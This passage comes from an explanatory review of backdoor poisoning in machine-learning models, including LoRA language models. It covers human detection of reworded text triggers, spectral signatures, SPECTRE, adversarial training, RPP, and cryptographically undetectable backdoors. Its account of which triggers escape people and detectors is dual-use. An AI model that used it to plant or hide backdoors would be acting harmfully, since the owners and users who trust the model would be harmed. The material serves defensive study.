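Coarser triggers can still work after an image is photographed. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model still classified 98% of the clean images correctly and gave the target label to 96% of the warped ones. Dao and colleagues point out that physical objects are harder to use as triggers because their size, position, lighting and colour change from one photograph to the next. The model has to learn to recognise the object under all these conditions, and a fixed vector η cannot describe that variation.

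### Tables, programs and text

In a table of numbers, the size of a change has little to do with whether people notice it. An age of 41.0003 looks odd because ages are normally whole numbers, while changing 41 to 42 would attract no attention. If a column is zero in every clean row, anyone who checks its minimum and maximum will see even a tiny nonzero entry.

People rarely read the thousands of features that a malware detector uses. A user is more likely to notice if the program stops working, so the attacker has to choose features that can change without breaking it.

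A change to text can't be faint, because a word is either there or not, so whether people notice a trigger depends on whether it seems out of place. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) tests this with 34 students, 18 of them in computer science. For each of four backdoors, the students saw five text inputs and picked the one they thought contained the trigger, judging only by how natural the inputs sounded. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

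One trigger was a complete sentence, and 97% of the students found it. After the researchers reworded it to suit its context, 44% did, still more than twice the rate for guessing. For a second sentence trigger, the detection rate fell to 24% after rewording, close to chance. The attack worked almost as well with the reworded sentences. Two other backdoors used the topic of the text as the trigger, and the students found these less often than chance, although the topic was in plain view.

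Some studies use a language model as the judge instead of people. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) has GPT-4 score how well a trigger blends into a request, based on odd words, fluency, relevance to the topic and position in the text. The criteria are sensible, but GPT-4's scores might not match what people notice.

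## Can a defender find the trigger?

If a model can separate triggered inputs from clean ones, a statistical test might too. The defender is at a disadvantage, because training pushes the model to fit the attacker's label on exactly the poisoned samples, while the defender does not know which samples those are. How well a test works depends largely on whether the defender has some data known to be clean.

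### Measuring what lies outside the clean subspace

With a trusted clean sample, the defender can compute its mean m and the subspace that the data span around it. If P is the projection onto that subspace, the part of an input x that lies outside it is

(x − m) − P(x − m).

An input's residual is the length of the part of it that lies outside the subspace fitted to clean data. If clean data lie exactly in a flat subspace, every clean input has a residual of zero, and adding a trigger η at right angles to the subspace gives a residual of ‖η‖. Any nonzero residual then reveals the trigger, however short it is. An exactly unused direction is therefore best for an attacker who wants a tiny trigger, but it also makes the trigger easiest to detect for a defender who measures residuals.

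Noise makes the test much weaker. Suppose there are 3,000 directions outside the subspace, and clean inputs vary along each with a standard deviation of 0.01. A typical clean residual is 0.01 × √3,000, or about 0.548. A trigger of length 0.1 is 10 standard deviations along its own direction, but it raises the typical residual only to about 0.557. Clean residuals vary by about 0.007 from image to image, so many clean images have a larger residual than a typical triggered one. The residual combines noise from all 3,000 directions, while a model can respond to the trigger's direction alone.

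The trusted sample also has to be large. In a small sample, many directions look unused by chance, so new clean photographs would also have large residuals.

### Looking for an extra direction of variance

Without trusted data, the defender can look for the variance that the poison adds. The poison shifts a fraction ρ of the training samples by ‖η‖ along v. If the shift is independent of the rest of the sample, it raises the variance along v by ρ(1 − ρ)‖η‖². Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most, and the trigger's direction might be one of them.

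On raw images, the trigger direction v is usually not the direction of highest variance. If clean data have a standard deviation of 0.01 along v, 1% poison with a trigger of length 0.1 roughly doubles the variance there, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Other directions may have thousands of times as much variance, so PCA returns those instead. The defender first has to whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that clean inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction. The trigger's length then equals its standardised length L.

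Take whitened data with d = 3,072 dimensions, n = 50,000 samples and 1% poison. A trigger with L = 3 raises the variance along v from 1 to about 1.09. With unlimited data, that would be enough to find it. But in a finite sample, some directions appear to vary more than others by chance. Even without poison, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix would range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², which is 0.57 to 1.56 here. The trigger's direction stands out from this range only if

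ρ(1 − ρ)L² > √(d/n).

The right side is 0.248, so L must be above about 5.0. Statisticians call this setting the spiked covariance model, and Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved a threshold of this kind in 2005 for complex-valued data. The standard formulas for the model give these values:

| Standardised length L | True variance along the trigger | Largest sample eigenvalue | Cosine between its eigenvector and the trigger |
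|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.56 | near 0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.56 | near 0 |
| 6 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 2.11 | 0.94 |

The threshold is higher when there is less poison. With 50 poisoned samples instead of 500, it is about 16 standard deviations.

Searching each class separately lowers the threshold. If there are ten equal classes and all 500 poisoned samples carry the same label, they make up about 9% of the samples with that label. The threshold in that class is then about 3, even though the defender has far fewer samples. It rises to about 9 with 50 poisoned samples and about 14 with 20, the number in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack.

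These figures assume independent Gaussian data, a fixed trigger, and many samples and dimensions. They also assume that the defender knows the clean covariance well enough to whiten the data, and that the classes do not differ in any other way. Real images contain more extreme values than Gaussian data, which can hide a trigger or cause false alarms. The threshold also applies only to PCA. A test that uses other information, such as the shape of the distribution along each direction, might find a shorter trigger.

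### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes the best-known test of this kind. The defender trains a network on the suspicious data and records each sample's features from one of the later layers. For each class, the defender finds the direction in which the features vary most and scores each sample by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The defender then removes the samples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

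Tran and colleagues prove that this method separates poisoned from clean samples if their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² bounds the variance of both groups in every direction. That distance is 7.7σ for 10% poison and 24.5σ for 1%. This requirement is stricter than the Gaussian threshold because it covers distributions of any shape. Because σ² bounds the variance in every direction, the required distance is the same even if the trigger lies where clean data vary little.

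The test failed on raw pixels because clean images varied too much. It worked on learned features, and Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger strongly predicts the label. In one experiment, images of cars with a single brown pixel were labeled "cat". Adding them to the cat images raised the largest singular value of the features, which measures spread along the main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

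On CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images in one class, the method often removed every poisoned image. In the worst of the main results, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. The method also discards many clean images, because it removes 1.5 times the suspected maximum number of poisoned images from every class. With a maximum of 250, it discards 3,750 images from ten classes, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

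SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) adds whitening. It estimates the clean covariance with a method that limits the influence of outliers, uses that estimate to rescale the features, and then looks for unusual directions. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains why the whitening and the robust estimate both matter. Without whitening, a harmless direction with high variance can mask the poisoned samples, and the filter then removes clean samples and increases the poisoned share of the data. If the defender whitens with the ordinary covariance of the poisoned data, every direction ends up with the same variance, including the trigger's, and PCA picks one at random.

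Researchers still use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies them for models that process program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) includes them in a defence for federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Used alone, they now detect many attacks poorly, as a comparison below shows. Some attackers adapt their attacks to the detectors they are likely to face, so a detector's success against older attacks can overstate how well it works.

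### Adversarial training as a detector

In adversarial training, a model must correctly label each training input even after the worst permitted change to it. Manoj and Blum prove that this can expose a backdoor. Their robust loss is the share of training samples that the model gets wrong under at least one permitted trigger. For a linear rule with margin γ, for example, the permitted triggers could be all shifts shorter than γ.

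Poisoned data makes the robust loss hard to reduce. The loss on a clean non-target input x is zero only if the model gives x + η the non-target label, but the poisoned samples are inputs of the same kind with the target label. No model can fit both labels on most samples.

If the correct rule makes no robust errors on clean data, its robust loss on the whole training set is at most ρ, because it can only be wrong on poisoned samples. The model with the lowest robust loss must do at least as well, so it makes robust errors on at most a fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) of the clean samples. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the owner gets a model that resists the trigger on about 99% of clean training inputs, even if they never notice the poison. At a high poisoning rate, the loss may be high enough for the owner to reject the dataset.

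Manoj and Blum's theorem turns this into a guarantee for new data. With enough samples, the learner either obtains a model that resists backdoors or correctly rejects the training set, with high probability. The owner does not have to know the trigger's direction, only a set of permitted triggers that includes it. This makes the result well suited to short triggers, since all shifts up to a small length can be in the set. But the owner also has to find the model with the lowest robust loss, which can take an impractical amount of computation. (The margin theorem gives a similar warning sign for learners with bounded weights.)

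Manoj and Blum tried an approximate version on MNIST with a faint X in the top left corner. No pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 0 as the target label, the adversarially trained network gave these results:

| Poisoning rate | Robust loss in training | Ordinary training error | Error on clean test digits | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
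| 5% | 13% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| 15% | 24% | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 27% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| 30% | 41% | 33% | 6% | 5% |

With ordinary training, the attack succeeded 100% of the time at every rate above zero, and the training error stayed at 1%.

Adversarial training was better at preventing the backdoor than at detecting it. At a 5% poisoning rate, the robust loss was only four percentage points above its clean value, and the owner would need to know that clean value to notice the difference. The ordinary training error is easier to interpret, because in every row it is close to the clean error plus the poisoning rate, which suggests that the network did not fit the poisoned samples. Even without poison, adversarial training doubled the error on clean test digits, from 1% to 2%. MNIST is also an unusually easy dataset for this kind of training, and Manoj and Blum leave open how well adversarial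 training detects backdoors in deep learning more generally.

### Filtering and robust learning

An owner could try to remove the poison first or to learn a robust model despite it. Manoj and Blum prove that these two problems are nearly equivalent, so a method that solves one leads to a solution for the other.

Suppose at most a third of the original samples were poisoned, a filter keeps almost all the clean ones, and some model has a low robust loss on the filtered dataset. Training for low robust loss on that dataset then gives a model that also resists triggers on new data.

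For the converse, suppose an algorithm can learn a robust model from poisoned data. The owner could split the dataset in half, train on one half, and delete every sample in the other half that the model gets wrong under some permitted trigger. A robust model gives a poisoned sample x + η the non-target label, which differs from the attacker's label, so the owner deletes it. The procedure removes few clean samples, because the model rarely gets them wrong under any permitted trigger. The owner then swaps the halves and repeats.

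The equivalence is only approximate because the learning algorithm has to tolerate twice the share of poison that the filter does, since all the poison might fall in the half of the split above that is used for training. The result concerns how much data each task needs. It extends to computing time only if the owner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as they can for linear classifiers with suitable sets of short triggers.

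### RPP

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, test each sample for stability instead of looking for a direction. They briefly train a model on the suspicious data until it has learned the backdoor, then make three copies of each sample with random noise added. A sample's score is the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the three copies. They expect a strong trigger to keep the prediction fixed, so they flag samples with unusually low scores.

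The defender sets the threshold using the scores of a small set of clean calibration images. With 100 images and a nominal error rate of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. A new clean score is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps around the 100 calibration scores, so it falls below the threshold with probability 6/101, or about 6%. This holds only if the new image is exactly comparable to the calibration images.

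In the experiments, false alarms were often far more common. Against corner patches, the detector flagged 5.9% to 29.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, depending on how unequal the classes were. One possible reason is that the model had trained on the images it inspected but not on the calibration images. Networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, which would lower the scores of harmless training samples.

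Lin and colleagues also offer a certificate that the detector will catch sufficiently long triggers. Let u be the standard deviation of the noise in each value, p the probability the model gives to the target label for the triggered input, and q an upper bound on the chance that noise alone gives the clean input that label. Let ζ be an upper bound on the triggered input's score. They state that detection is certain if

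‖η‖ ≥ u(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability function Φ. With u = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.49 and q = 0.16, the required length is about 1.

A standard property of Gaussian noise supports half of this claim. A shift of length ‖η‖ can raise the chance of the target label under noise from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖η‖/u). So if the trigger is shorter than the formula requires, the target probability must fall by more than ζ, and the score exceeds ζ. But a longer trigger need not have a low score, because a model can respond to a long trigger and still stop responding when noise is added. The theorem assumes that the score is at most ζ, and Lin and colleagues use the detection threshold as their estimate of ζ. Any sample that meets this assumption would be flagged by definition, so the certificate adds little.

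The measured results are stronger evidence for the method. Lin and colleagues compared it with 12 other defences on versions of CIFAR-10 with unequal classes. The table shows the share of poisoned samples each method caught, with the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged in brackets:

| Attack | Spectral signatures, 2:1 classes | RPP, 2:1 classes | Spectral signatures, 100:1 classes | RPP, 100:1 classes |
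|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 55.6% (1.2%) | 96.7% (3.2%) | 29.7% (5.3%) | 100% (9.2%) |
| WaNet | 60.0% (8.2%) | 90.6% (8.8%) | 30.6% (5.5%) | 70.3% (24.9%) |
| Adaptive Blend | 16.1% (3.9%) | 86.7% (11.2%) | 20.3% (5.2%) | 69.2% (15.4%) |
| Narcissus | 8.3% (7.7%) | 95.6% (16.9%) | 0% (1.2%) | 67.4% (18.7%) |

The ratios compare the largest class with the smallest. RPP detected far more poison than spectral signatures, but it also flagged more clean images. False alarms outnumber correct detections when poison is rare, as they do with human inspectors. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a detector that caught 90% of the poison and flagged 10% of the clean samples would flag 11 clean samples for every poisoned one.

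Lin and colleagues also tested corner patches shorter than 0.8, with a poisoning rate of 10% to keep the attack effective. RPP caught 99.7% of the poison when the classes were the same size, but 46.5% when the class ratio was 200:1. RPP's central assumption is least plausible for very short triggers, since random noise can easily cancel a small shift.

### Traces in inputs, features and weights

A trigger that leaves little trace in one place can leave a clear one elsewhere. In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues measured these traces, which they call footprints, in the inputs and in the network's features and weights, for 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate on ResNet-18.

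The measurements can rank triggers differently, as they do for Narcissus and the corner patch. The silhouette score, one measure of feature footprints, is near 1 when poisoned and clean samples form well-separated clusters and near 0 when the clusters overlap. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, it was 0.355 for the patch and −0.007 for Narcissus, although both attacks succeeded at least 98.9% of the time. But in attacked test images, the Narcissus trigger was about 10 units long, compared with 2.8 for the patch.

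Tajalli and colleagues tested how general this was by ranking the attacks by each measure and correlating the rankings within each dataset. Measures of the same kind agreed fairly well, with average correlations of 0.69 for inputs, 0.61 for features and 0.50 for weights. The correlation between different kinds was −0.09 for inputs and features, −0.28 for inputs and weights, and 0.42 for features and weights. A different attack had the smallest footprint in each of the three places.

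Failed attacks complicate the comparison, because a backdoor that the network never learned leaves few traces. Adaptive Patch had the smallest feature footprint, but at 5% poison on CIFAR-10 it succeeded only 30% of the time. When Tajalli and colleagues kept only attacks with a success rate of at least 80%, it still had the smallest footprint, but this was based on a single result.

A value can also be abnormally low. On one measure of how strongly a network's channels can affect its output, a clean CIFAR-10 network scored 6.09, while networks with the Grond backdoor scored 3.18 and 3.60. Tajalli and colleagues count low values as small footprints, but a defender who knew the usual range might find these suspicious.

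In a comparison of the footprints with the results of ten defences, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, each defence tended to work best against attacks with large footprints in the place it examined. None worked as a general measure of how well hidden an attack was. Many of the footprint measures require the trigger itself, so researchers can use them to study attacks but defenders usually cannot compute them.

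None of the input measures accounts for the covariance of clean data, so the study cannot show whether triggers in low-variance directions leave smaller footprints than other triggers of the same length.

### Removing the trigger without finding it

An owner can also try to remove every trigger at right angles to the clean subspace. The most direct way is to project each input onto that subspace before the model receives it. Projection removes these triggers completely and, if clean data lie exactly in the subspace, leaves clean data unchanged.

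For real images, the owner has to choose how many directions to keep. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. Projecting onto those 216 would erase a trigger along any of the remaining eigenvectors and shorten a random trigger to about √(216/3,072), or 27%, of its length. The owner might not need trusted data to find these directions. A faint trigger adds too little variance to enter the top 216, which hides it from PCA on raw images but also lets projection remove it.

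Projection also removes 5% of the clean variance, including fine detail that might help to distinguish the classes. It leaves any wrong labels in the training set. Resizing and JPEG compression have a similar effect on fine patterns, and they also lose clean detail.

Adding noise during training works differently. If each input value receives independent noise with standard deviation u, the expected squared error of a linear model becomes

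(w·x − y)² + u²‖w‖²,

so noise has the same effect as a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² and half the average squared error as the loss, λ equals u². A penalty of 0.0005 corresponds to noise of about 0.022, or nearly six grey levels.

A stronger penalty raises the minimum length of a working trigger. In the earlier example with a fixed penalty, that minimum was √(λ/ρ), so a penalty four times as strong doubles it. But the penalty also shrinks the weights on clean features. For squared loss and uncorrelated features, it multiplies the weight on a feature with variance s² by s²/(s² + λ). If λ is 0.0005, a useful feature with a variance of 0.0005 loses half its weight, while one with a variance of 0.05 loses only 1%. The weights on rare or subtle features shrink most, and the model may need some of those features. *Backdoor Learning Curves* supports this approach, since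 stronger regularisation slowed the learning of backdoors in its experiments, but it does not establish a penalty that is safe for every task.

Adding noise at test time is less promising. In a linear model, noise makes each score more variable but leaves the trigger's average effect unchanged. The RPP experiments suggest the same for deep networks, since most triggered images kept their predictions under noise better than clean images did. Enough noise to remove those backdoors would therefore damage accuracy on clean images first. Shorter triggers might be less resistant.

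### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the clean data. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label, and ordinary datasets contain many such features.

Suppose one camera has a faulty pixel that is always slightly bright, and its owner photographs only aeroplanes. The images from this camera use a direction that no other images use, and they all have the same label. An attacker could produce the same dataset by brightening that pixel in a few correctly labelled aeroplane photographs. Since the two datasets are identical, any algorithm that examines only the data must give the same answer for both.

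The detectors above avoid this problem by relying on additional assumptions. The residual test and RPP require trusted clean data. Spectral signatures require the poison to cause the most unusual variation in its class, and adversarial training requires a list of changes that should not affect the label. When the poison has wrong labels, a person who recognises the objects can supply the missing information. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and build a detector with theoretical guarantees under that assumption. A weak backdoor in a dataset with strong natural features might not satisfy it.

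This argument limits how certain a defender can be about intent, but unusual directions can still be useful evidence. An owner who finds the faulty pixel may want to remove it even if nobody put it there on purpose, because a model that relies on it will make mistakes when the camera photographs something else.

### When the attacker trains the model

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a different kind of impossibility result. They assume the attacker trains the model and delivers it to a customer, and so controls far more than the data.

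One backdoor construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A customer who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Someone who inspected the model's internals might still notice the part that checks signatures.

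A second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer has random weights and training adjusts only the weights after it. The attacker chooses first-layer weights that contain a secret pattern. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from truly random ones.

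A data-poisoning attacker could not carry out either construction, because the owner picks the architecture and the random starting weights. The proofs also depend on the limits of practical computation, whereas in the faulty-pixel example even an unlimited computer could find no difference in the data. Goldwasser and colleagues also conclude that an attacker can deliver a finished model to customers that no efficient test can distinguish from an adversarially robust classifier, even though every input has a small change that flips its label.
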